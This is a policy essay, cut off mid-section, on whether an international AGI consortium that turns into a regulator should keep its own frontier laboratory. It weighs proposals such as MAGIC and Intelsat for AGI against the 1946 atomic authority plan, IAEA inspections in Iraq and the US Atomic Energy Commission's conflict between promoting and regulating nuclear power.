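# Whether a former exclusive AGI developer turned regulator should keep building frontier models

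## The proposal and the three options

An exclusive consortium is a proposed international body that would hold the sole legal right to train AI models above a set threshold. Governments would found it by treaty, forbid all other such training within their borders, and concentrate the most advanced work in one secure project. Its advocates want to end the race between companies or states to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all the work people do. They fear that competitors in this race will build something dangerous before anybody knows how to control it, and a sole developer would have no competitors. As of December 2026, no such consortium exists.

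A monopoly like this might well end. Its members might conclude that the dangers have become manageable, the treaty might expire, or cheaper training methods might let so many people build forbidden models that a ban stops working. Governments would then have to decide who may train frontier models (models at or near the highest level of general capability reached so far) and on what conditions. The consortium would be an obvious candidate to regulate this, since its staff would know more about such models than anyone outside, and its member states would already have systems for detecting large training runs. It would become a *successor regulator*, licensing and auditing the developers it used to exclude. Each developer would be a *licensee*, needing the regulator's permission to train or release a frontier model. The regulator would still have a laboratory, or at least what its laboratory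 had produced. What it should do with that depends a good deal on how the consortium built its models.

### MAGIC

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) set out the most uncompromising version in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. MAGIC would be the world's only advanced AI facility, and signatory states would outlaw advanced development everywhere else. The legal limits would be based on computing power. Training a model takes a countable number of arithmetic steps, or floating-point operations (FLOP), and the largest runs need so many specialised chips that a cloud provider can detect them. The paper suggests two thresholds. A run above the lower "Frontier Threshold" would face closer monitoring, stringent reporting requirements and regular audits by the country where it takes place. Above the higher "Horizon Threshold", governments would prohibit training by default, with an exception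 for MAGIC. The paper proposes that cloud providers refuse customers whose training runs reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

They expect to lower that figure over time, because better algorithms achieve the same capability with less computing. They also concede that a compute threshold may stop working once advanced models are small and cheap to build. In that case, the monopoly could end without anyone deciding to end it.

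The facility would keep its work secret. Hausenloy and colleagues point to the Manhattan Project, which stayed hidden although some 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. They propose isolated hardware, biometric access controls, background checks and "lifestyle monitoring" of staff. Scientists' work would be compartmentalized, and they would sign non-disclosure agreements with penalties that include prison, as well as non-compete clauses to keep them out of similar AI projects after they leave.

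Such clauses make little difference while the monopoly lasts, when any similar project would be illegal anyway. Once it ends, the clauses would stop the people who know most about training frontier models from working for a licensee. A successor regulator that closed its laboratory would therefore have to release them from the clause or leave much of the world's expertise unused. Secrecy could also leave a regulator with safety methods that it considered too dangerous to pass on to the companies it supervises. Hausenloy and colleagues want MAGIC to vet its research before sharing it even with scientists from signatory countries, because a method for getting more out of a small model could make the largest models far stronger.

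MAGIC's mandate would be to develop safer architectures while restricting "today's black-box, foundation model method", that is, the training of very large networks whose internal computations nobody understands. Its scientists would start from models at about the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, and try to match their abilities with provably safe systems. If they succeeded, they would slowly extend those systems; otherwise, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Candidate designs include "cognitive emulations", which mimic human-like processes to stay within predictable limits, and an "open agency" design, which separates a system's model of the world from its planning and acting.

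MAGIC's mandate would thus commit its staff to one family of designs and against another throughout the years of monopoly. A successor regulator would inherit both the staff and the commitment, and if developers keep building what they build now, most licence applicants would bring black-box models, the kind MAGIC had rejected. These conditions favour *own-design bias*, a regulator's tendency to write rules or judge applications in favour of the designs it developed itself. The preference might be correct, since Hausenloy and colleagues hold it because nobody can say where the abilities of a black-box system stop. But they admit that substantial empirical evidence for the safer architectures is lacking, and that none of their candidates could compete with a black-box system given more computing power. That weakness does no commercial harm under a monopoly, but in an open market the regulator's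 own designs would lose unless its rules held the others back, and an outsider would have trouble telling whether a rule served safety or protected the regulator's designs.

Miotti (2025), in *Taking control*, makes MAGIC both developer and regulator from the first day. Only MAGIC could train models above a "moratorium threshold". Companies could also train between that threshold and a lower "danger threshold", regulated by MAGIC or by a regulator it had certified, but the burden would be on them to present evidence of safety beforehand. MAGIC would not regulate training below the danger threshold. Miotti puts the cap at 10²⁴ FLOP, which he describes as about the size of ChatGPT. Member states would end the monopoly by raising or abolishing the moratorium threshold. MAGIC would keep both roles, but its biggest licensees would then be doing the same work as its own laboratory.

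### Contracting the work out

A later design leaves building AGI to companies. Forethought's research note *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (January 2026) is modelled on Intelsat, the intergovernmental organisation that began running a shared system of communications satellites in the 1960s. The note is useful here for its detail, although Forethought presents it as work in progress and "almost certainly off-base in the specifics".

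The founding members of "Intelsat for AGI" would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and four countries important to the supply of chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Votes would depend on investment, and the United States would hold 52 per cent of them. The organisation would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. It would own the resulting models and all other intellectual property. If the technology allows, each founding member would hold an encrypted part of the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

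Forethought's draft treaty would also give the organisation the power to license training. Members could train models above 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the MAGIC figure, only with its approval and under oversight to confirm that the new model could not meaningfully automate AI research. So this body too would rule on other developers' plans while its own contractor was still at work.

The design's distinctive feature is that the treaty would be temporary. Members would have to make "definitive arrangements" within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner. If necessary, an expert committee would decide whether AGI had arrived. Forethought wants "at least a short-term monopoly", long enough for the developer to slow down at dangerous moments, and wants to avoid locking in major decisions where it can.

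Contracting out development changes what there is to divest. MAGIC would employ its scientists, so selling its laboratory would mean transferring people, code and machines together. Intelsat for AGI would have models, computing power and a contract. It could formally leave development by letting the contract lapse, but the know-how would stay with the contractor's staff. The contractor would then presumably apply for a licence, and the regulator would be judging a firm whose methods it had paid for over many years and whose models it might still own. The regulator's members would also have a financial stake in the outcome, since they draw profits in proportion to their investment.

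A clean exit would therefore require the organisation to give up property rights and income, which is harder to ask of governments than closing a building. Forethought lists the transfer of intellectual property to a private company among the decisions that need a two-thirds majority. With 52 per cent of the votes, the United States could block such a transfer but not force one through. Keeping a laboratory would also be difficult, because an organisation that had always contracted out development would have few researchers of its own and might have to build even a modest testing group from nothing.

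### Separate institutions from the start

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) divides the work among four institutions. National regulators would require risk assessments before large training runs and could eventually decide whether a model may go on the market. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would set standards and monitor compliance. A Secure Chips Agreement would deny the most advanced chips to countries outside the regime. A partnership of the United States, its allies and leading Western companies would build the models. The agency could oversee both the partnership and the firms and public bodies that received its models, much as the IAEA monitors an enrichment plant and the power stations it supplies.

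This comes close to *structural separation*, in which regulation and development sit in legally distinct bodies with separate leadership and budgets. The agency would not be assessing anyone's work against its own, but some conflict of purpose would remain, because Belfield gives it the IAEA's "dual mandate" and it would have to promote frontier AI as well as guard against its misuse.

The partnership would also become dominant gradually. It would run a pilot project, invest more if the pilot went well, and then absorb the remaining private and national projects. Manufacturers would sell the newest chips to the partnership first, perhaps at some point exclusively, "for a specified period", and others would get the older generation. Belfield does not want to ban private frontier training. Afterwards, private developers could buy new chips again and would answer to regulators that had never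 had their own frontier laboratory to protect.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) had earlier made a similar division, with separate institutions for setting standards, developing and distributing frontier systems, and conducting safety research. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) does not rely on a monopoly. It proposes that "AI bridge powers", countries with real talent and computing power but too little of either to keep up alone with the United States and China, jointly build frontier models in competition with everyone else.

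These texts offer very little on how exclusivity would end. Hausenloy and colleagues write that MAGIC could lay the groundwork for long-term regulation, but they do not say when or how its sole right would lapse. Belfield mentions a period of exclusive chip sales without giving its length or describing what follows. Forethought sets a deadline but leaves the content of the definitive arrangements to whoever negotiates them. The question does not arise for the bridge powers, because their partnership would not exclude anyone.

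### Full laboratory, safety laboratory, divestment

A successor regulator could take one of three courses. One is to remain a *full laboratory*, which would keep training its own frontier models while licensing other developers. Abecassis and colleagues project that the cost of the largest single training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and that of the leading computing cluster from $3 billion to more than $20 billion, though they warn that the underlying method is unreliable. Belfield expects a decision on the next, larger generation of models every one to two years. To stay at the frontier, the regulator would have to raise such sums repeatedly, after losing any income from its monopoly.

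With a *safety laboratory*, the regulator would keep researchers and computing power for testing and safety research but train no frontier models. Much of the work would be *confirmatory research*, which a regulator does to check its licensees' safety claims, not to develop products. The laboratory would depend on access to models built by others. Ho and colleagues, writing about a free-standing international safety project, warn that it could struggle to get adequate access to models, and that drawing safety researchers away from frontier companies may not be worthwhile. A regulator could ease the first problem by making access a condition of the licence, but that would not stop the laboratory from drawing researchers away from those companies.

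*Divestment* means that the regulator closes, sells or hands over all development work and then relies on inspections, evidence from applicants and tests by others. A sale would turn the old laboratory into a licensee, probably the strongest one, while a transfer to another public body would amount to late structural separation. A regulator that keeps a laboratory of either kind can still try *internal separation*, which divides staff, information and reporting lines within a single organisation.

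One argument for keeping development is that the regulator would better understand the models it oversees. Belfield points out that governments often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained or even released it. A regulator that trains comparable models would find out for itself, and could judge whether a developer's account of a risk was plausible and whether a safeguard was as burdensome as the developer claimed. Development could also help with recruitment. Hausenloy and colleagues expected MAGIC to attract the best people through its exclusive resources and cutting-edge research, and a body that only reviews other people's work has less to offer them. Building models would also make the regulator more independent, because without its own it depends on its licensees for the systems it tests and for much of the expertise needed to test them. Abecassis and colleagues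 similarly argue that states able to build frontier AI will be rule-makers in its governance and the rest will be rule-takers.

A counterargument is own-design bias, which can arise without bad faith. People who have spent ten years making one approach safe will tend to see the risks of another approach more clearly than those of their own. A regulator with a full laboratory would also compete with its licensees for customers, scarce chips and staff, so it would benefit from every delay in issuing a licence. Applicants would have to show the regulator how their models work, knowing that it also employed a rival team. Abecassis and colleagues note that frontier developers protect their advances mainly as trade secrets, because a patent would oblige them to disclose crucial technical information. Applicants might therefore tell the regulator as little as the law allowed.

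### The position in late 2026

For now several companies compete at the frontier, and they disagree about how fast to go. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) lists executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX among those who have urged a slowdown, and the heads of Nvidia and Meta among those who want to press ahead. In September President Trump brought top executives together to sign an agreement that relies mainly on self-regulation. American securities markets have long used this approach, with dealers policing one another through their own organizations.

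Other governments have asked for more in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), dated 21 September, with the leaders of Norway and Finland first on the list of signatories. They want mandatory testing before release, independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks, and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also ask UN member states to explore an international institution that would set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. They do not propose giving this institution a laboratory, so it would start in roughly the same position as a successor regulator after divestment. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the European Commission as supporters. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France,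 Japan and India had not signed. Without the United States and China, an international licensing body would cover few frontier developers.

The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), issued in November, states that no state, company or international organisation can manage all these risks alone, which is an awkward premise for an exclusive consortium. On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year and to establish independent, credible oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that this meant common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify their risks. In Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation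 to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he names aviation, medicine and nuclear energy as technologies that earned public trust because their makers had to answer for them. In 1946, governments had also debated a plan for an Atomic Development Authority, an international body that would both build nuclear technology and police it.

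## The 1946 plan for an atomic authority that would build and police

Five consultants to the American State Department designed the Authority in a little over seven weeks at the start of 1946. Their leader was David Lilienthal, chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power and development agency. The group's most influential scientist was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos bomb laboratory during the war, and the other three were business executives. They set out their plan in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report because Dean Acheson chaired the committee that appointed them.

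Barnard and colleagues began by trying to make inspection work. Under the schemes then popular, nations would run their own mines, reactors and enrichment plants, promise not to build bombs, and let inspectors in. But much of the process of producing material is the same for power as for bombs, so inspectors would have to find out what the operator intended. They cite an estimate that a single plant for enriching uranium (raising its share of uranium-235, the kind usable in a bomb) would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check individual people as well as instruments and accounts. Even then, nations would suspect one another, which would give each of them a reason to cheat.

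The consultants therefore proposed to take dangerous work out of national hands. They considered an activity dangerous if it helped solve one of the three main problems of making a bomb: obtaining the raw materials, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235 of the right quality, and turning these into a weapon. The Authority would control the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines, refineries and production plants, and do all research on atomic explosives. Inspectors would no longer need to ask about motives, because anyone else who opened a uranium mine would be breaking the law whatever the ore was for. MAGIC would work the same way, but with very large training runs instead of mines.

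### Why the police should also build

Inspectors would still have to know what a forbidden plant looked like. In 1946 that was easy, because the American enrichment plants at Oak Ridge were enormous and used huge amounts of power. The consultants thought that such plants would probably always be like this, but somebody might invent a process that inspectors would fail to recognise. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* predicts that a mere police body would fall behind "within a very short period of time". The authority's staff had to be at least as inventive as the people trying to evade them, and the consultants believed that the staff could manage this only by designing and running reactors and exploring for ore themselves.

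The argument shows that whoever polices the field must do research at its forefront, but it does not quite show that they must also operate plants, because a good laboratory might be enough for the research. Barnard and colleagues treated research, development and operation as one package, perhaps because under their plan nobody else could lawfully operate the dangerous plants.

The Authority would also have to define what counted as dangerous and revise that definition over time. Much of what the plan left to nations was safe only because of *denaturing*, which meant contaminating plutonium or uranium-235 so that it would still work as fuel but not readily as an explosive. The consultants warned that better methods might one day defeat this, or that other materials might prove explosive. The Authority would study atomic explosives mainly to learn of such changes before anyone else. The consultants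 argued that only the best-informed agency could tell dangerous work from safe work.

The consultants' own line did not hold up well. Wu (1972) points out in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress, that denaturing had still not been demonstrated in practice 25 years later, and that uranium had been found in places where nobody expected it in 1946. The consultants had unlimited access to the wartime project, and one of them had run its bomb laboratory, yet they still relied on a technical forecast that failed. They did insist that the line would need constant re-examination. Wu also notes that they wanted to keep thorium out of licensed reactors but could not say why, because it was still secret that thorium turns into a bomb material there. A regulator that bases its rules on secret research will often be unable to explain them.

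*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* also argues that developing atomic energy would help the authority recruit better staff. It compares the people who would take a purely policing job with those who had joined the squads enforcing Prohibition. An authority that also developed atomic energy could hope to attract the sort of able young people who were then joining the airlines, because it would offer them a share in something new and growing. The report gives no evidence for this beyond the comparison, though it is easy to believe.

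The consultants also expected the Authority to make the plants it built easy to inspect. It could plan their layout and audit system with this in mind, leave a uranium deposit unmined if its output would be hard to account for, or prefer one enrichment method because it was easier to control. The consultants attached great weight to "unifying at the planning stage the requirements of development and control".

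### Licensees that could not compete

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed letting nations, and companies through them, build three kinds of reactor under licence: small ones for research, others for making radioactive materials for medicine and industry, and, after some years, power stations. Applicants would submit their designs to the Authority, which would approve them or suggest improvements. It would check, for instance, that a power reactor had no opening where the operator could insert uranium or thorium to breed new bomb material. The Authority would own the denatured fuel and lease it out, and the lease would give its staff the right to enter the building.

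These visitors would be researchers and engineers from the Authority's own laboratories. At a research reactor they would be both fellow scientists and inspectors. At a power station their main purpose might be to offer engineering advice, and they would see what was going on as they did so. The consultants thought this would be far more effective than any direct attempt to inspect. If the Authority suspected a violation at a site it had no right to enter, it might put its evidence to the International Court and ask for access.

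A licensee could be open with such visitors. It was not allowed to do the dangerous work, so in that field the Authority had no rivals to hold back and nothing to gain from a licensee's secrets. But even with a complete monopoly on that work, the Authority would have shared the electricity market with its licensees. Its production reactors would generate power as a by-product, and the consultants expected them to supply about half of all atomic power if the industry grew large, with licensed stations supplying the rest. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* lists the relation between the two among the difficult questions for a future charter. It suggests that the Authority might hand over its power at the plant and let the host nation decide how to distribute and use it.

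### After a monopoly

Governments never created the Authority, so the plan offers an argument but no practical experience, and the argument assumes a permanent monopoly. Under a successor regulator, several developers would lawfully be doing work once reserved for the consortium, so the work itself would no longer be proof of a violation. The regulator would have to find out whether any of them was breaking the conditions of its licence, which the consultants considered far harder than discovering an operation that should not exist.

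The regulator would also lose most of the advantage of planning for inspection. A licence can require a developer to keep certain records or give auditors certain kinds of access, but the regulator would be adding these requirements to other people's designs. If it kept a full laboratory, its experience would come from systems it had built to be easy to audit, while its licensees would have built theirs to sell.

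The regulator would still need knowledge, and might need more of it, because several competing developers will probably find more new methods than one. But it could now learn from those developers by demanding documents, testing models and placing staff inside companies, whereas a 1946 Authority that built no production plants would have had nobody to learn from. It would need researchers good enough to understand what developers showed them and to suspect what they left out, and a safety laboratory could employ such people. A full laboratory would do better only if training frontier models teaches its staff things they could not learn from access to other developers' models. That is plausible, but the consultants never had to argue for it.

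Somebody would still have to draw the line between safe and dangerous work, and the best-informed body might no longer be impartial. Even under the 1946 plan, reclassifying an activity as dangerous would have transferred it from nations to the Authority. The consultants wanted to keep the Authority from expanding too far, but left open which changes it could make alone and which would need approval from the United Nations or individual governments. A successor regulator with a full laboratory could use such a decision to stop a competitor, which strengthens the case for requiring outside approval.

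The argument about staff would also be weaker, because the Authority would have been the only lawful employer for the most dangerous and advanced work, while a successor regulator would be one of several employers. Keeping a full laboratory would not guarantee it the best people.

### The inspectorate that governments chose

The American financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised plan to the United Nations in June 1946. According to *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), Baruch added inspections and sanctions that no member of the Security Council could veto, and the United States would begin to destroy its bombs only after the plan was in force. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. The UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the American principles that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. In May 1948 the commission reported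 an impasse.

In between, the Soviet Union proposed to separate inspecting atomic plants from running them, two jobs the consultants had combined. *A forerunner of the NPT?* (Goldschmidt, 1986) reprints the proposal. Nations would have kept all their own plants, and an International Control Commission would have inspected them. The commission would also have had research laboratories, to keep up with new discoveries and maintain a skilled staff, but it would have done no weapons research. Its laboratories would have been close to a safety laboratory. The Western majority rejected the proposal because it would neither prevent the diversion of material nor detect secret plants. Goldschmidt, a French adviser who had helped write the rejection, afterwards wondered whether the West had missed a unique chance, since Western governments adopted much the same approach to inspection 20 years later.

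The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, applies that approach. Summerscales describes it as a weaker version of the Authority, and explains that uranium had by then proved too abundant for anyone to control all the mines. The IAEA builds neither power reactors nor weapons. States declare their nuclear material, and IAEA inspectors check that it is where it should be. A successor regulator would have a broader task, because it would also have to judge whether a new kind of model was dangerous. Wu observed in 1972 that the IAEA's inspectors were professionals in safeguarding nuclear material, unlike the visiting researchers of the 1946 plan.

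### What the inspectors missed in Iraq

Before the Gulf War of 1991, IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha twice a year. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) reports that the facilities they saw occupied not much more than a quarter of the site. Meanwhile, Iraq was running a secret weapons programme with an estimated 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. After the war it admitted to nearly 400 tonnes of uranium that it had never reported. Its main enrichment method used calutrons, which send a beam of uranium ions through a magnetic field to separate the lighter ions from the heavier ones. At its design capacity, the calutron plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, could have produced enough uranium for one or two bombs a year.

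This is weaker evidence for the consultants' view than they might have thought, because the United States also overlooked the calutron, which it had used in the Manhattan Project and then abandoned. Davis and Kay, who both served as inspectors in Iraq, describe the failure to consider it as a major error by intelligence agencies and independent experts as well as by the IAEA (*Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, 1992). American analysts had discounted calutrons because they had been slow and inefficient in the 1940s, as the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* recounts. They did not allow for what Iraqi engineers could gain from microprocessors and fibre optics. Having built these machines did not make the United States better at spotting them than an agency that had built nothing, and the experience may even have misled it. A regulator with a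 full laboratory could likewise dismiss a design that its own staff had once given up.

The rules were a larger part of the problem. The IAEA safeguarded only material that a state had declared. It could have asked for a special inspection elsewhere in Iraq but never did, and Davis and Kay know of no government that asked it to. In Hansard (1991), a British minister tells Parliament that the inspectors' reports on declared facilities had not indicated any significant diversion. But even at Tuwaitha, Iraq had put uranium into a fuel bundle meant only for display and extracted about three grams of plutonium from it, far too little for a bomb.

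Experience of building did help once inspectors could look around. In May 1991 the first team to visit Tarmiya noticed a huge electricity supply, which did not fit Iraq's claim that the site made transformers. Thorne reports that experts who had worked on the Manhattan Project's calutrons then studied the team's photographs. Their analysis and new intelligence, including a defector's account, made the site's purpose clear. So the inspectors needed people who had built such machines, but not necessarily recently or as members of the IAEA's staff. That may not carry over to AI. The consultants had warned about rapid change, and a plant that veterans of the 1940s could still recognise is a poor test of that warning. Someone who last trained a frontier model even five years ago would be a much less useful guide to today's models.

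### Borrowed knowledge

Governments responded to Iraq by giving inspectors wider rights, and did not ask the IAEA to build anything. The Additional Protocol, a voluntary model agreement of 1997, requires states that accept it to give inspectors more information and access to more places. The IAEA maintains that, with this authority in 1991, it would have prevented most of the secret work in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha. That is plausible for buildings next to those that inspectors already visited. To find Tarmiya, they would first have needed a reason to look there, perhaps from published sources or other states. An AI regulator could likewise ask to see a developer's whole research programme, not only the models the developer submits.

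The IAEA does have laboratories, at Seibersdorf near Vienna. They analyse samples that inspectors bring back, to confirm what a batch of nuclear material contains or to find traces of undeclared work in dust from walls and equipment. This is close to confirmatory research, but the laboratories do not develop reactors. Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, reports that samples from declared batches were very useful in Iraq. However, several dust samples were contaminated at the IAEA and led to false accusations, and the agency later introduced strict precautions.

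The IAEA depends on its members for much else. All its inspectors have to train at Los Alamos, still an American weapons laboratory, on measuring instruments often invented there. In 1991 it had no expert on gas centrifuges, Iraq's other main method of enrichment, and brought in specialists from Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States. The five recognised nuclear powers nominated the weapons experts. Western intelligence officers briefed inspectors in Bahrain before they entered Iraq. About nine in ten of the inspectors who seized the programme's records from two Baghdad office buildings that September were American.

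Such help can damage an inspectorate's credibility. Kelley, an American weapons engineer who took part in the inspections, writes that the United States offered its large nuclear emergency team for the job, but that the team was not used, partly because nobody would have trusted an all-American inspection. A successor regulator without a laboratory might have a worse problem. The IAEA could borrow experts from states other than the one under inspection, but most experts on frontier models would work for licensees, so the regulator would be asking one company's staff to examine a competitor.

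An inspectorate can also learn from its own work. When Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003, the IAEA could send its own centrifuge experts because it had gained so much experience in Iraq. It still had to borrow weapons experts, because most of its members have no nuclear weapons and it must not teach their nationals how to make them, a restriction peculiar to its field. The IAEA has been careless with some of what it learned. Kelley recounts that it lost its files on the daily work of the 1993 inspections in South Africa, and that some turned up in 2008 and were shredded. By then most of the people who could have replaced them from memory had probably left. A laboratory that used such knowledge every day would be less likely to lose it.

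Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the inspectors' judgement was better than that of the governments they had once relied on. By then the IAEA had a large permanent team for Iraq and documented that the country no longer had a nuclear programme. The US and British governments preferred their own intelligence, which was wrong, as SIPRI's *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors* describes.

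## The United States Atomic Energy Commission and its division in 1974

In 1946, while the United Nations was debating the Baruch Plan, Congress set up the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a federal agency under five commissioners, and gave it almost complete control of nuclear technology in the United States. Private companies could not use atomic energy commercially or see most of the technical data. In 1954 Congress allowed companies to use atomic energy commercially and told the AEC to license them. The AEC kept its laboratories and went on developing reactors, so for the next twenty years it was much like a former exclusive AGI developer that becomes a regulator and keeps building frontier models, though the AEC's authority was only national.

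### A licensor that needed its licensees

Congress ended the monopoly mainly because of the Cold War, not because reactors had proved safe, according to *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010). Walker and Wellock were both historians at the agency that later took over the AEC's regulatory work. Officials feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would overtake the United States in civilian nuclear power, although nobody expected to need the electricity soon. The members of an AI consortium might also open up their field out of rivalry, before the main safety questions are answered.

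Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the AEC had to make weapons, encourage commercial nuclear power and protect the public from its hazards. It did not plan to run the power stations itself. Its chairman, Lewis Strauss, believed that industry would reach competitive nuclear power fastest by building full-scale plants. In January 1955 the AEC offered to do research for companies in its own laboratories, to subsidise some of the companies' own research, and to waive for seven years the charge for using government-owned fuel. The companies would pay for construction.

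Many Democrats in Congress found this too slow. In 1956 a bill that would have made the AEC build six pilot plants, each of a different design, narrowly failed, and the agency knew that Congress might try again. It needed to show that private firms were building reactors, which they could not do without its permit. A consortium that sold its own models would gain from delaying other developers' licences, whereas the AEC gained from issuing them. The AEC's record is therefore weak evidence on whether a regulator would hold back competitors, but much better evidence on whether it would go easy on licensees whose success it needed.

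The AEC still showed a bias toward its own designs, in the form of leniency. In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor at Lagoona Beach, Michigan, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. A breeder turns common uranium into plutonium, making more fuel than it uses. The AEC had built the first experimental breeder and badly wanted the technology to succeed.

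The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, reviewed the application and told the AEC privately that there was not enough information to be sure the reactor could run at that site without endangering the public. Strauss told a congressional committee that he would attend the ground-breaking on 8 August, before the AEC had decided on the permit. The AEC refused to show the panel's report to the governor of Michigan, and on 2 August the commissioners granted a conditional permit by three votes to one. Harold Vance, one of the three, admitted that they would not ordinarily grant a permit before they were satisfied about safety, but said that waiting "might delay a very important program".

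Ten years later, during a test, two of the reactor's fuel assemblies partly melted. Pieces of zirconium, which the builders had installed to limit the damage from a melted core, had come loose and blocked the flow of coolant. The accident did not endanger the public, but a regulator with no development programme to protect would have had less reason to take the risk the commissioners took.

### Dividing the staff

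The Michigan case led Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to ask whether one agency should promote nuclear power and another regulate it. Its staff advised against this split in 1957, mainly because recruiting good people for purely regulatory work would be hard. Lilienthal's consultants had worried about the same thing in 1946. Congress instead made the panel's reports public and required a public hearing on every reactor application.

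The AEC tried to separate regulation from promotion internally. In 1957 it created a separate licensing division, but the division's head, Harold Price, still answered to the general manager, who also oversaw the development programmes. Once a case went to a hearing, the licensing staff could no longer discuss its merits privately with the commissioners. The AEC had rejected the idea of having Price report directly to the commissioners, partly because it would duplicate supporting staff. In 1961 it adopted the idea and made Price director of regulation, which left only the commissioners in charge of both promotion and safety.

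The commissioners were still responsible for both developing and regulating nuclear power. The regulatory staff also depended on the development side for much of its evidence, because the AEC's Division of Reactor Development and Technology ran the safety research and allocated its funding. The regulators sometimes could not find out what a project would cost or when it would finish, and they had little time to press for answers. Walker and Wellock report that the regulatory staff grew by about 50 per cent between 1965 and 1970, while its licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600 per cent.

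### The dispute over emergency cooling

The reactors in those applications were also much larger than any utilities had run. Operators had experience with units of 200 megawatts or less, and manufacturers were selling units of 800 to 1,100 megawatts. If a large pipe broke and a reactor lost its cooling water, the chain reaction would stop, but radioactive decay would keep heating the fuel. Experts trusted a small reactor's containment building to hold even if the core melted. A large core gives off more decay heat, but manufacturers had not enlarged containment buildings in proportion.

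The AEC set up a task force in 1966 at the advisory panel's urging. In 1967 the task force conceded that a melted core might break through the containment building. Public safety therefore depended on the emergency core cooling system, which floods the core with water after a pipe break. Nobody had tested such a system in a working reactor under accident conditions.

The AEC was building a test reactor in Idaho, called LOFT (for "loss of fluid test"), in which researchers would break a pipe on purpose to see whether the emergency water cooled the core. In 1967 they hoped to run the first tests with nuclear fuel in 1971, but by early 1970 the AEC didn't expect to start until late 1974. The contractor had managed the project badly, the AEC had changed the purpose of the tests halfway through, and strict quality standards had slowed construction. Money was also short, and the government's budget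 office asked why spending on safety research should keep growing when the AEC was already licensing reactors as safe.

Milton Shaw, who ran the reactor development division, had to divide the available research money. The commissioners and the Joint Committee wanted a commercial breeder as soon as possible, and breeders also needed safety research. Shaw cut research on light-water reactors, the type utilities were buying, from more than $30 million a year in the mid-1960s to about $23 million between 1968 and 1971. Breeder safety research received $5.2 million in 1969 and $7 million in 1970. These sums were modest, and the breeder explains only part of the delay. But regulators needed data on light-water reactors for dozens of pending licences, and Shaw, who was responsible for the breeder, decided how much they would get.

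To prepare for LOFT, researchers in Idaho ran four cheaper "semiscale" tests in November and December 1970. They heated a model core electrically, let its cooling water escape through a break, and then injected emergency water. Steam pressure in the vessel kept the emergency water from reaching the core, and about 90 per cent of it ran out through the same break.

The model was a poor copy of a power reactor. Its core was nine inches long instead of 144, and it had one coolant loop instead of two to four, so the emergency water had fewer ways to reach the core. The tests showed that the calculations behind real systems could be badly wrong, since nobody had predicted the result, but they did not show that those systems would fail. The researchers could not easily follow up the result because they had taken the model apart to build a better one and had no money to reassemble it, and eight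 of the twelve people working on support for LOFT were about to lose their jobs.

The AEC tried to keep the results quiet, even from the Joint Committee. As Walker and Wellock explain, it was under pressure to license plants faster, and its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, was seeking President Nixon's support for the breeder reactor. The AEC issued interim criteria for emergency cooling less than a month after the story reached the newspapers in May 1971. In an accident, the cladding, the metal tube around the fuel, must not get hotter than 2,300°F (1,260°C), and no more than one per cent of it could react with water or steam. Designers also had to assume that any emergency water injected while the reactor was losing pressure would be lost. The criteria forced a few plants to reduce their power by between 2 and 8 per cent, but the AEC issued them before its own task force had finished studying the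 problem.

### What the laboratory scientists said

Scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which the AEC funded, had been testing the cladding. Manufacturers said it would hold below 2,700°F. In the Oak Ridge tests it became brittle after two minutes at 2,500°F and after 35 minutes at 1,950°F. Brittle cladding can shatter, and if the core then collapses, water can no longer flow through it. The researchers also found that hot fuel rods might swell to more than double their size and block the water, whereas industry tests had put the limit on swelling at 60 per cent.

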